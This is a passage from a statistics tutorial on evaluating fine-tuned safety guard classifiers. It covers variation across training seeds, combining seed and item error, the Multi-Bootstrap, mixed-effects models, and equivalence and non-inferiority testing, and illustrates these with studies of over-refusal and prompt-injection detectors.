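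Sharing a seed doesn't guarantee a positive correlation. In Alderete and colleagues' comparison of full fine-tuning with LoRA, two encoders with the same seed were trained on the data in the same order and started with the same values in their classification heads. The correlation between their scores over 15 seeds was −0.36, and pairing widened the 90% interval for the difference from 1.17–2.95 points to 1.08–3.04. With only 15 pairs, that correlation is compatible with zero, so the shared seeds probably had little common effect. The evaluator should choose between a paired and an unpaired test before seeing the scores.

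Shared seeds can still help organise the runs. The same team ran both arms of each seed on the same machine, so that a difference between machines could not be mistaken for a difference between recipes.

### How large seed variation is in practice

Published standard deviations across seeds range from a fraction of a point to nearly 20 points, depending on the training recipe and even more on the benchmark.

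| Study | Trained model | Runs | Score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | RealGuard, 3 billion parameters | 3 | Mean F1 over three tasks | 0.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | RealGuard, 8 billion parameters | 3 | F1 on HarmBench prompts | 4.1 |
| Alderete and colleagues | LoRA guard trained to give a verdict and a reason | 9 | Balanced accuracy in the tuning domain | 1.3 |
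| Alderete and colleagues | The same guard | 9 | Over-refusal on OR-Bench | 14.5 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Reasoning model, 36 billion parameters | 3 | Mean accuracy on Greek questions | 4.4 |

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 for its three runs. It puts the error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points and describes the training variation as about twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error from the questions is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is 2.5 times that. This ratio is very uncertain, because the study's 95% interval for the standard deviation between seeds runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

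The run that scored 68.7 did so partly because it omitted the required answer line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. The rate of such formatting errors could also vary between seeds for a guard that writes its verdict as text, so the evaluator should report the share of unreadable verdicts for each seed.

The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that the project had measured with single runs, and the third run overturned five conclusions the team had already written down. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, as summarized by Alderete and colleagues, about 10% of comparisons with a single run of each method showed an improvement that wasn't there, and about 75% of real improvements were missed.

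### Matching the number of seeds to the noisiest benchmark

Across the eight configurations that Alderete and colleagues trained, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.4 to 2.0 points in the tuning domain and 8.8 to 19.6 points on over-refusal. For the two guards trained to give a reason, it was 1.3 and 1.5 points in the tuning domain, and 14.5 and 12.9 points on over-refusal. Two guards trained with the same recipe can therefore score almost the same on data like their training data but differ widely in how often they flag harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones.

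For the first of those guards, nine seeds give a margin of ±1.0 point in the tuning domain and ±11.1 points on over-refusal. Reducing the over-refusal margin to ±1.0 point would take about 800 training runs. More test prompts wouldn't help, because with 15,000 harmless prompts the standard error from sampling prompts is already under 0.4 points for a single run.

A team that sets its number of seeds from a pilot on the tuning domain will therefore usually run too few. It needs enough seeds for the noisiest benchmark it wants to make a claim about. If it can't run that many, it can still report the interval for that benchmark without drawing a conclusion. In the running example, five seeds are plenty for A and too few for D.

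Changing the training recipe sometimes reduces uncertainty with less compute than adding runs. When Alderete and colleagues cut the learning rate of their LoRA encoders to a quarter, mean balanced accuracy rose by 1.9 points and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 2.0 to 0.65. But the team can't average the new runs with the old ones, because the recipes differ. Some of the variation in over-refusal may also come from threshold shifts, and refitting the threshold for each seed might remove it.

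### RealGuard's test against a fixed score

Liu and colleagues used a one-sample test of this kind to assess the RealGuard gains. At each size, they treated each run's mean F1 as one observation and tested the three observations against the fixed GuardReasoner score.

| Size | Mean gain in F1 | 95% interval | t | p | p after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +1.21 | 0.80 to 1.62 | 12.63 | 0.0062 | 0.0123 |
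| 3 billion | +1.76 | 1.28 to 2.25 | 15.58 | 0.0041 | 0.0123 |
| 8 billion | +0.96 | 0.67 to 1.25 | 14.12 | 0.0050 | 0.0123 |

Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive when a study runs several tests. With three tests, the evaluator multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. Here the products are 0.0123, 0.0100 and 0.0062, so all three corrected p-values are 0.0123.

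The design is suited to testing whether the recipe improves these three checkpoints, because it compares each RealGuard model's score with the fixed score of its own base guard.

The small p-values depend on assuming normality. A sign test, which counts only how many runs improved, gives p = 0.25 for three gains out of three. Three runs are also too few to show whether the recipe occasionally fails.

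The test also can't show that RealGuard's training method is better than GuardReasoner's, because another run of GuardReasoner's method would have given a different score. If GuardReasoner's score varied as much between seeds as RealGuard's does, the intervals would be twice as wide but would still exclude zero. However, one released checkpoint isn't enough to estimate that variation.

Part of RealGuard's 1.76-point gain over GuardReasoner at 3 billion parameters may reflect an unlucky training run for GuardReasoner. On the XSTest refusal test, GuardReasoner's F1 is 81.12 at that size, but 91.10 at 1 billion and 93.44 at 8 billion. RealGuard's F1 at 3 billion is 92.72, and the difference on this one test of 449 items accounts for nearly half of the gain.

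Liu and colleagues trained a fairer baseline by continuing GuardReasoner-style training from the same checkpoints. It scored 0.65, 1.63 and 1.41 points below RealGuard at the three sizes. These comparisons use one run per arm, so a two-sample test isn't possible.

These intervals omit the error from sampling test items, which may not be small. The refusal task has 2,174 items, and the 3-billion-parameter RealGuard classifies 92.7% of them correctly. The standard error from sampling items is therefore about 0.6 points for one guard, while the standard deviation between seeds is 0.3 points. Comparing the two guards' verdicts item by item would probably reduce the sampling error in the difference between their accuracies.

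Averaging over tasks hides much of the variation between seeds. At 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation across seeds is 0.12 points for mean F1 but 4.1 points for F1 on the 239 HarmBench prompts, where the gain is 0.9 ± 10.1 points. At 1 billion, F1 on those prompts fell from 96.98 to an average of 85.61, a loss of 11.4 ± 6.5 points. If all the prompts are harmful, recall fell from 94% to about 75%. The F1 loss is the largest among the 13 benchmark results at that size. It would not be statistically significant after Holm's correction over all 13, but it is still a good reason to run more seeds before using the 1-billion-parameter guard against such prompts.

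## One interval for seeds and items together

On benchmark D, the average loss of 4.0 points has a standard error of 1.7 points from the choice of prompts and another 1.7 from the training seeds. An interval for new prompts and new seeds has to combine the two.

### Seeds, items and their interaction

Let x_si be +1 if the guard from seed s is right on item i and the base guard is wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. We can split this value into four parts:

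x_si = δ + a_s + c_i + e_si

Here δ is the recipe's average effect. The seed effect a_s is the amount by which the guard from seed s differs from that average over all items. The item effect c_i is the amount by which the recipe's effect on item i differs from its effect on a typical item. The remainder e_si is the interaction, which covers cases such as one guard happening to miss a prompt that its siblings catch. If these parts have variances V_seed, V_item and V_int, the variance of the mean over K seeds and n items is

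Var(d̄) = V_seed/K + V_item/n + V_int/(Kn)

The formula assumes crossed data, meaning every guard scores the same items. An unlucky draw of items then affects all five guards, so training more guards does not reduce V_item/n. Likewise, adding items does not reduce V_seed/K.

The two standard errors that the team can observe don't exactly match the first two terms. Each guard's score includes its own luck on these items, so the variance between the five scores contains V_int/n as well as V_seed. Each item's average over the five guards also contains some of that luck, so adding the two squared standard errors counts V_int/(Kn) twice.

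We can estimate the excess on D. The standard error from items was 1.91 points for the guard from seed 4 and 1.7 points for the mean over five guards. If seed 4 is typical, averaging over the five guards lowered the squared standard error from 3.66 to 2.89, a drop of 0.77. Averaging shrinks only the interaction, to a fifth of its size, so the drop is 4/5 of V_int/n, and V_int/n is 0.96.

| Part | Formula | Squared points on D |
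|---|---|---|
| Seeds | V_seed/K | 2.61 |
| Items | V_item/n | 2.70 |
| Interaction | V_int/(Kn) | 0.19 |
| Total | | 5.50 |

The total gives a standard error of 2.35 points, while adding the two observed components gives 2.39. The excess makes the interval slightly too wide, which is harmless here. To remove it, a team can estimate V_int from the saved verdicts by subtracting each guard's mean and each item's mean from x_si, adding back the overall mean, squaring the results, and dividing their sum by (K − 1)(n − 1). The team then subtracts V_int/(Kn) from the sum of the two squared standard errors.

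The table also shows that adding only seeds or only prompts can reduce the standard error on D by a limited amount. It would still be about 1.6 points with five seeds and unlimited prompts, and about the same with unlimited seeds and the same 400 prompts.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues designed a bootstrap for crossed data, which they call the Multi-Bootstrap. Each replicate has four steps:

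1. Draw K seeds with replacement from the K available.
2. Draw n items with replacement from the n in the test.
3. Score the model from each drawn seed on the drawn items.
4. Average the scores over the drawn seeds.

Across many replicates, the spread of the averages estimates the error from both seeds and items. All models in a replicate share one draw of items, which preserves the crossed structure.

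Sellam and colleagues demonstrated the method on two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT. They either continued training existing models on text with the gendered pronouns swapped or trained new models on such text from the start. They had 25 models of each type and measured bias as a correlation over 60 occupations. Training from the start lowered the correlation by 0.064 more than continued training did. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, so an analyst who ignored the small number of occupations would have reported a clear improvement. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132.

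They prove that the method works by splitting the error into a seed part, an item part and an interaction, and showing that the interaction becomes negligible as the numbers of seeds and items both grow. The proof covers metrics that are averages over items, such as accuracy, but they expect the method to work for other metrics, including AUC.

In a finite sample, the bootstrap counts the interaction about three times, once from resampling the seeds, once from resampling the items, and once from combining the two draws. On D this would raise the total by 0.38 squared points, which is again small.

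### Adapting the method to a fixed panel

The original method has one test set, while the running example has four benchmarks, a base guard and a stated set of weights. For a fixed panel, a replicate becomes:

1. Draw five seeds with replacement, and use this draw on every benchmark.
2. Within each benchmark, draw as many unsafe items as it has, and as many safe ones.
3. Score the base guard and the drawn fine-tuned guards on these items.
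4. On each benchmark, average the fine-tuned scores over the drawn seeds and subtract the base guard's score.
5. Average the four differences with the stated weights.

After about 10,000 replicates, the interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Every replicate uses the same benchmarks. An evaluator would resample the benchmarks only to make a claim about benchmarks outside the panel.

Suppose step 1 draws seeds 3, 1, 5, 3 and 2. On the original items, the average differences for this draw are +6.3 on A, +0.9 on B, −1.7 on C and −2.6 on D, and their equal-weight average is +0.7. Drawing new items in step 2 then changes each difference slightly.

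Step 3 differs from Sellam and colleagues' advice for a fixed baseline. When the baseline has only one score, such as a reported human average or the result of a single released model, they recommend putting an interval around the new models' average and noting where the baseline falls relative to it. A team that fine-tunes a guard can usually run the base guard too, so it has the base guard's verdict on every item and can keep the precision that comes from pairing.

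The other refinements of the item bootstrap also apply here. If several items share a source, step 2 draws sources instead of items. If the recipe includes setting a threshold, the evaluator refits the threshold in every replicate. If a guard's verdicts vary between passes, the evaluator averages over passes before averaging over seeds, as Sellam and colleagues do with repeated fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model.

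A comparison with a control arm needs seeds drawn separately for each arm and one draw of items shared by both. Drawing the seeds separately treats the arms' seed errors as uncorrelated. Sellam and colleagues consider this assumption safe because they see little reason to expect a negative correlation, which would make the interval too narrow.

### Two mistakes with crossed data

Some bootstrap code resamples items separately for each seed it draws. This would be right if the team had collected separate prompts for each guard. With crossed data, it averages the item sampling error over the five guards, even though they were all tested on the same prompts. On D, the estimated item error would fall from 1.7 points to about 0.9.

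Putting all the verdicts in one table and treating the rows as independent is worse. D has 400 prompts and there are five guards, so the table would have 2,000 rows. If all five guards disagreed with the base guard as often as the one from seed 4 does, the standard error would be 0.86 points, and the 95% interval for the loss would run from −5.7 to −2.3. This standard error is less than half the correct one because the calculation assumes 2,000 separate prompts and 2,000 separate training runs, so the evidence against the recipe looks stronger than it is.

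### Why every benchmark needs the same seed draw

The pooled effect combines each guard's scores across benchmarks, and those scores can rise and fall together. In the running example, the guard from seed 2 has the lowest score on all four benchmarks and the guard from seed 3 has the highest. With equal weights, the pooled effects for seeds 1 to 5 are +0.5, −2.5, +2.5, −1.1 and +0.6. Their standard deviation is 1.9 points, so the standard error from seeds is 1.9/√5, or 0.85 points.

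If the evaluator drew seeds separately for each benchmark, a replicate could combine seed 3's result on A with seed 2's result on D, as if one guard had produced both. Good and bad luck would then partly cancel across benchmarks. The same mistake is easy to make by hand, by combining the four seed standard errors as if they were independent:

¼ × √(0.35² + 0.50² + 0.89² + 1.67²) = 0.50

This is 41% smaller than the correct figure of 0.85.

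The item errors, however, can be combined this way because the four benchmarks contain different items. They contribute ¼ × √(0.7² + 1.0² + 1.0² + 1.7²), or 0.58 points. The standard error of the pooled effect is therefore √(0.85² + 0.58²), or 1.03 points. With the wrong seed error, it would be 0.77.

A shared draw can also make the interval narrower. If some seeds produce stricter guards, which catch more jailbreaks but flag more harmless look-alikes, their gains on one benchmark are partly offset by losses on another. The pooled effect then varies less than it would if the benchmark scores varied independently. The evaluator doesn't need to know which pattern holds, because drawing each guard with all its benchmark scores preserves either one.

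### Too few seeds to resample

The Multi-Bootstrap's guarantee applies when the numbers of seeds and items are both large. Sellam and colleagues had 25 seeds, but most guard studies have three to five. With so few seeds, the interval is too narrow for two reasons.

The first is that the bootstrap treats the observed seeds as the entire population. The spread of five values around their own mean is smaller, on average, than their spread around the true mean. The usual standard deviation corrects for this by dividing by K − 1, but resampling in effect divides by K. This multiplies the standard error by √((K − 1)/K), which is 0.89 for five seeds, and so makes it too small. In the example, it falls from 0.85 to 0.76.

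The bootstrap also leaves out the uncertainty in the standard deviation itself, which the larger t multiplier accounts for. With five seeds, the multiplier should be 2.78, but taking the middle 95% of the replicates is equivalent to using about 1.96. For seed variation alone, the pooled effect has a margin of ±1.5 points with the bootstrap and ±2.4 with the t-interval.

The next table applies both corrections to other numbers of seeds. It assumes that results are normally distributed across seeds and leaves out the error from items.

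| Seeds | Bootstrap margin as a share of the t margin | How often a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 25 | 93% | 93% |

Running more replicates doesn't help, because they all draw on the same few guards. Drawing four seeds per replicate instead of five would correct the standard error, but the margin would still be only ±1.7 because the multiplier would stay at 1.96.

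The p-value that Sellam and colleagues define has the same weakness. It is the share of replicates in which the estimated improvement is negative, and with five seeds this share will usually be too small.

### Adding a seed term to the item bootstrap

One remedy is to bootstrap only the items and add the seed error as a separate random term. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) built an interval like this for a study of leaked test questions. They fine-tuned four small language models on the public wording of 100 maths problems, with four seeds per model. Compared with problems left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so about 76% of the gain carried over.

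In each replicate, Opoku and Banahene drew the problems once for all models and seeds, and added a seed component estimated from each model's four runs. The 95% interval for the share that carried over was 50% to 113%. Adding three runs per model to the original one moved the estimate from 77% to 76% and did not narrow the interval. They explain that every run uses the same problems, so extra seeds can't average out the error from the choice of problems.

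For their main interval, they drew the seed component for the leaked wording separately from the one for the paraphrases. With a shared draw, the interval narrowed to 54–105%. The share is a ratio, so errors that raise or lower both gains together partly cancel. In the guard example, the pooled effect is a sum, so such errors add up and the shared draw widens the interval.

For a guard comparison with few seeds, the added term should follow a t-distribution. The procedure is:

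1. Draw new items within each benchmark and class, keeping all five seeds.
2. Recalculate the pooled effect.
3. Draw a random number from a t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, multiply it by the seed standard error, and add the result.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. For the pooled effect in the example, the margin is about ±2.6 points.

There is also a more cautious rule that needs only a calculator:

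d̄ ± t × √(SE_seed² + SE_item²)

The multiplier t still has K − 1 degrees of freedom. The rule is conservative because it also applies this large multiplier to the item error, which the team knows quite precisely from hundreds of items.

| | Combined standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A: held-out tuning data | 0.78 | +3.8 to +8.2 |
| B: other harms | 1.12 | −2.6 to +3.6 |
| C: jailbreaks | 1.34 | −6.2 to +1.2 |
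| D: harmless look-alikes and harmful counterparts | 2.39 | −10.6 to +2.6 |
| Pooled, equal weights | 1.03 | −2.9 to +2.9 |

When the intervals account for variation across both seeds and items, only the gain on A is clearly different from zero. The result for C changes most. Its interval excludes zero when it accounts for only seeds (−5.0 to just below 0) or only items (−4.5 to −0.5), but includes zero when it accounts for both.

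The choice of method also matters. The Multi-Bootstrap figures in the next table are approximate and leave out the extra counting of the interaction.

| Method | Margin for the pooled effect | Interval for C |
|---|---|---|
| Items only | ±1.1 | −4.5 to −0.5 |
| Multi-Bootstrap | ±1.9 | −5.0 to 0.0 |
| Item bootstrap with a t-distributed seed term | ±2.6 | −5.6 to +0.6 |
| Cautious hand rule | ±2.9 | −6.2 to +1.2 |

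The item bootstrap with a t-distributed seed term is a reasonable default for three to ten seeds. The hand rule is useful for checking published results because it needs only the two standard errors, but its intervals are too wide when nearly all of the error comes from the items, as on A. With 20 or more seeds, all the methods that include both seed and item error give similar intervals, and the Multi-Bootstrap is convenient because it handles any metric.

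### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model can estimate the same variances in one step. For a fixed panel, it could take the form

x_sbi = δ_b + a_sb + c_bi + e_sbi

for seed s, benchmark b and item i. The four values of δ_b are fixed, and the other terms are random. The model has to allow a guard's seed effects on the four benchmarks to be correlated, or it will repeat the mistake of drawing seeds separately.

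The model separates the interaction from the other terms, so it counts the interaction only once. It can also use incomplete data, for example if a crash prevented one guard from being scored on B. With complete data, a linear model of this kind offers little beyond the variance formula.

Five seeds are too few to fit the model well. With four benchmarks, it has four seed variances and six correlations, and the team must estimate these ten numbers from only five guards. A common simplification gives each guard one effect shared by all benchmarks and an extra effect for each benchmark, and assumes the same variance on every benchmark. That assumption would be badly wrong in the example, where the variance between seeds is 0.6 squared points on A and 14 on D. With few seeds, software may also estimate a seed variance of zero, and the interval then includes only the uncertainty from items.

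The default intervals in many packages use the normal multiplier of 1.96, so they are too narrow for the same reason as the bootstrap. A common correction is Satterthwaite's approximation, which calculates degrees of freedom from the relative sizes of the variances. For the pooled effect, it gives 8.6 degrees of freedom and a margin of ±2.34 points. This is slightly narrower than the t-interval for seeds alone, ±2.36, even though it also includes the item error. The approximation works better when the seed variance is estimated from more runs than it is here.

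Analysts often fit a logistic model to right and wrong verdicts. The model estimates effects on the log-odds scale, so the team has to convert them to differences in balanced accuracy. It can't estimate differences in F1 or AUC directly, but a bootstrap can recalculate both metrics in each replicate.

### Three tests of one detector

*PIDS-Bench* shows what can happen when a study tests seeds and items separately. The researchers wanted to stop two prompt-injection detectors from flagging harmless prompts about security. They retrained each detector using five seeds with 419 such prompts added to its training data and five seeds without them. They then tested the detectors on 600 harmless prompts written for the benchmark and 872 from public collections.

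| Detector and test prompts | False-positive rate without and with additions | p, paired t-test over seeds | p, Wilcoxon test over seeds | 95% item bootstrap for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, written | 48.4%, 1.2% | 0.0003 | 0.0625 | −50.4 to −43.8 |
| DistilBERT, public | 46.1%, 39.0% | 0.13 | 0.125 | −8.4 to −5.8 |
| DeBERTa, written | 48.1%, 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.0625 | −51.5 to −44.5 |
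| DeBERTa, public | 31.4%, 31.0% | 0.90 | 1.00 | −1.4 to +0.5 |

On the public prompts, DistilBERT's false-positive rate fell by 7.1 points on average. The bootstrap interval is far from zero, but neither test over seeds is significant. A p-value of 0.13 with five pairs implies a standard error of about 3.7 points from seeds, while the width of the bootstrap interval implies a standard error of only about 0.7 points from items. The detectors from these runs almost certainly raise fewer false alarms on prompts of this kind, but another five pairs of runs could easily show no improvement.

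The hand rule gives a combined interval of about −18 to +3 points for the change, which includes zero. *PIDS-Bench* similarly calls the reduction suggestive rather than established, because the additions take effect through training runs. For the large effects on the written prompts, however, it relies mainly on the bootstrap, since the Wilcoxon test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs. Both choices are defensible, but fixing one combined interval in advance would avoid having to decide which test to trust for each result.

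Matching the runs by seed barely reduced the standard error in this comparison. It is 3.7 points with matching and would be about 3.8 without it, based on the reported standard deviations of 6.4 and 5.5 points.

The same issue affects the intervals for single rates. *PIDS-Bench* reports that DeBERTa, without the additions, flagged 31.4% of the public prompts, with a bootstrap interval of 28.8% to 34.2%. The standard deviation between seeds is 5.3 points, so an interval that accounts for both seeds and items would run from about 24% to 39%. The main finding still holds, because even 24% is far above the benchmark's target of 10%.

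### Individual runs and the average

Which of two methods is better can change from seed to seed, even when the average over seeds is fairly stable. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compares GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that shrink a language model by storing its weights in 4 bits. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and the seed in this study selects the sample. Like a new training seed, a new sampling seed produces a different model from the same procedure. For each seed, both methods used the same 128 passages.

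The study covered four models on two tests, MMLU and the maths problems in GSM8K, with five seeds for each of the eight combinations. In five of the eight, GPTQ scored higher with at least one seed and AWQ scored higher with another. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the two methods' average scores were 0.6 points apart, while GPTQ's own scores varied by 4.8 points between seeds. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, the averages were 9.7 points apart, and the same method scored higher with every seed.

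Singh then resampled seeds and items together and counted how often the ranking of the two averages reversed. The ranking reversed in fewer than 5% of replicates for six of the eight combinations, including three of the five where individual seeds disagreed. For the other two, both on GSM8K, the ranking remained uncertain even after averaging over five seeds.

Singh warns that resampling five seeds has limited resolution and doesn't show that five are enough in general. If nearly all the error came from seeds, the few-seed correction would make a reversal rate of 5% correspond to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11 in a t-test. This matters most for the MMLU results, where the larger of the two methods' standard deviations between seeds was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from items. Some rankings that look stable may therefore be less certain than the reversal rates suggest.

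A team that will train only one guard needs to know how much individual runs vary, not just the uncertainty of the average. If d_s is normally distributed across seeds, a 95% prediction interval for the next guard's difference on the same items is

d̄ ± t × s_d × √(1 + 1/K)

On D, the interval for the next guard is −4.0 ± 11.4 points, compared with ±4.6 for the average over seeds. With 100 seeds and the same standard deviation, the margin for the average would shrink to ±0.7, but the margin for the next guard would still be ±7.5.

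## Deciding whether the fine-tuned guard is better, worse or equivalent

After computing an interval for each benchmark, a team has to decide whether to release the guard or recommend the recipe. Most of the possible verdicts require an equivalence margin, m, the largest difference the team will treat as unimportant. The team should fix m before the runs, because the same interval can support different verdicts at different margins.

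### Four claims and their rules

All the intervals below are for the fine-tuned guard's score minus the base guard's.

| Claim | Rule |
|---|---|
| Superiority: the fine-tuned guard is better | The 95% interval lies entirely above 0 |
| Non-inferiority: it is not worse by more than the margin | The lower end of the 90% interval is above −m |
| Equivalence: any difference is smaller than the margin | The 90% interval lies entirely between −m and +m |
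| Inconclusive | The interval is too wide to support the claim or to rule it out |

The fine-tuned guard is worse if the 95% interval lies entirely below 0, and worse by more than the margin m if the 90% interval lies entirely below −m.

The equivalence rule comes from a procedure called two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is −m or lower, and the other tries to reject the hypothesis that it is +m or higher. The test statistics are

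T₋ = (d̄ + m) / SE and T₊ = (d̄ − m) / SE

where d̄ is the estimated difference and SE its standard error. The team can claim equivalence only if both tests reject, so the p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove that this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the margin. A 90% interval is enough because each test has an error rate of 5%, and the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

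When the base guard has a fixed score, the tests are one-sample tests with K − 1 degrees of freedom for K seeds. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses one-sample tests to compare two ways of reading information from the internal states of ten models. It averages the difference over seeds within each model, then tests the ten averages against a margin of ±0.03.

A difference can be real and still be smaller than the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings for a small tuned model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes zero but lies inside the margin of ±0.25.

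### Why a non-significant difference is not equivalence

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, especially after only a few runs.

Knopov and Shvai analyse Knopov's earlier comparison of two methods of training an image model. With two training runs per method, the average ROC-AUCs differed by less than 0.006. TOST with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33, so the result didn't establish equivalence. They then simulated experiments with the same variation between runs and found that two runs per method would establish equivalence only about 3% of the time. An 80% chance would require 12 runs per method, even if the methods were truly identical.

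The wording of a result should distinguish equivalence from a failure to detect a difference. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) tests whether a system that inserts reference material into prompts harms a model's answers to unrelated questions. In a test with one model, the interval of 0.00 to +0.13 was inside the margin of ±0.25 fixed in advance, which supports a claim of equivalence. In a test with five models, the interval for the riskiest group of questions ran from −0.63 to +0.05, which *The Copy Ceiling* reports as no regression detected, with equivalence not established. A guard report could use the same wording for benchmark D, where the interval for new seeds and prompts includes both zero and a loss of 10 points.

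### Setting the margin

The margin should depend on the practical consequences of a difference. Knopov and Shvai chose a margin of 0.01 AUC because they judged that a smaller gain wouldn't justify using the newer training method, which was more complicated to implement and tune. For a guard, the team can translate the margin into errors. If recall stays the same, a loss of 2 points of balanced accuracy on D means a 4-point rise in the false-positive rate, so the guard flags 8 more of the 200 harmless prompts. If that is too many, the margin on D should be smaller, or the team should set separate margins for recall and the false-positive rate.

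Some studies base the margin on measurement noise instead. Alderete and colleagues chose 2 points because it was about two standard errors of one run's score on their test set. That doesn't show that users would be indifferent to a 2-point loss. The same rule would also give a wider margin on a smaller test set.

The choice of margin can decide whether two models count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language-model designs by their loss, a measure of how well they predict text. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03.

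A margin chosen after the results to fit the interval can't support a claim of equivalence, because every interval would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that would contain each 90% interval and calls it an exclusion bound. The bound is still useful to readers because it shows that the data rule out effects at least that large. One of the paper's bounds is 0.427 standard deviations, which is too wide to be a sensible margin, so the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

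### A joint rule for guards

A team usually fine-tunes a guard to improve it on one kind of item, and hopes it won't get worse on others. The team can use a joint rule that allows it to claim an improvement only if the guard is superior on the target benchmark and non-inferior on every protected benchmark, each with its own margin. In the running example, A would be the target, and B, C and D would be protected.

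Sandoval and Topcu also required a guard to meet limits on both recall and over-blocking, but they compared each guard's measured rates with the limits. The rule here requires the whole interval to meet the limit, so a guard is less likely to pass a small test by luck.

Requiring every test to pass keeps false claims rare without any correction for the number of tests. Suppose the recipe loses more than the margin on D. The team then makes a false claim only if the test on D wrongly passes, which happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the results on A, B and C. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and TOST is an example with two conditions.

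By contrast, a rule that requires only one condition raises the chance of a false claim. If a recipe has no effect on any of four independent benchmarks, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 10%. With 13 benchmarks it is 28%. A team that plans to claim success for a gain on any benchmark therefore needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

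Good guards often fail the joint rule. If a guard has an 80% chance of meeting each of four conditions and the results are independent, it meets all four only 41% of the time. To meet all four 80% of the time, it would need about a 95% chance on each. Scores from the same guards are usually correlated, so these figures are approximate, but the 5% limit on false claims holds whatever the correlation.

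### Verdicts for the running example

Suppose the team fixed a margin of 2 points for every benchmark and for the equal-weight pooled effect. The intervals below use the cautious rule for combining seed and item error, with a 90% multiplier of 2.13.

| | Difference | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: held-out tuning data | +6.0 | +4.3 to +7.7 | Better by more than the margin |
| B: other harms | +0.5 | −1.9 to +2.9 | Non-inferior, equivalence not shown |
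| C: jailbreaks | −2.5 | −5.4 to +0.4 | Inconclusive |
| D: harmless look-alikes and harmful counterparts | −4.0 | −9.1 to +1.1 | Inconclusive |
| Pooled, equal weights | 0.0 | −2.2 to +2.2 | Inconclusive |

The recipe fails the joint rule. It passes on A, where the 95% interval is +3.8 to +8.2, and narrowly on B, but the intervals for C and D both include losses of more than 2 points. Those intervals also extend above −2, so the data don't establish such a loss. The team has good evidence of a gain in the tuning domain but too little evidence that the guard is safe to use elsewhere.

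Whether the pooled effect is equivalent to zero depends on which errors the interval includes. With seed error alone, the interval is ±1.8, inside the 2-point margin, and TOST gives p = 0.04, so the recipe's average effect on these particular items is equivalent to zero within that margin. Adding item error widens the interval to ±2.2 and raises p to 0.06, so the team can't claim equivalence on new items. The less cautious bootstrap with a t-distributed seed term gives an interval slightly wider than ±2.0, so the result would still be narrowly inconclusive.

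Even if the two guards were clearly equivalent on the pooled effect, they wouldn't be interchangeable, because the fine-tuned guard gains 6 points on A and loses about 4 on D.

### A model case: the October 2026 prompt-safety study

The comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning by Alderete and colleagues is a good example of how to run an equivalence test on guards. They added a classification head to the encoder from Ettin, a family of small language models, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning changed all 396 million of the encoder's existing weights, while LoRA trained about 8 million added ones. Every run made one pass through the same 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0. They tested every guard on their cleaned test split of 1,709 prompts.

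Alderete and colleagues made this comparison their only primary test, with 15 seeds per method and a margin of ±2 points of balanced accuracy. They chose the encoder over its sister model, a decoder, because it varied less between seeds in their pilot runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points against 2.6 to 3.5 for the decoder. An 80% chance of establishing equivalence would need about 14 runs per method for the encoder and 30 to 54 for the decoder, by Knopov and Shvai's formula.

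The first test used learning rates taken from earlier research. The second used 15 new guards per method, trained at learning rates chosen by an equal search on validation data.

| Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Difference | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier research | 82.57% | 84.63% | +2.06 | +1.17 to +2.95 | Inconclusive |
| From the same search | 84.45% | 84.07% | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 | Equivalent |

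Full fine-tuning clearly did better in the first result, since the 95% interval, 0.94 to 3.18, excludes zero. The result is still inconclusive about equivalence because the data can't settle whether the lead is larger than the 2-point margin. The same interval would have meant "not equivalent" with a margin of 1 point and "equivalent" with a margin of 3 points.

The search showed that LoRA had trailed because of its learning rate. On validation data, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its original rate than at its best one, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rates. In the second test, the two methods were equivalent even at a margin of 1 point. From the first test alone, a team could have wrongly concluded that LoRA makes worse guards.

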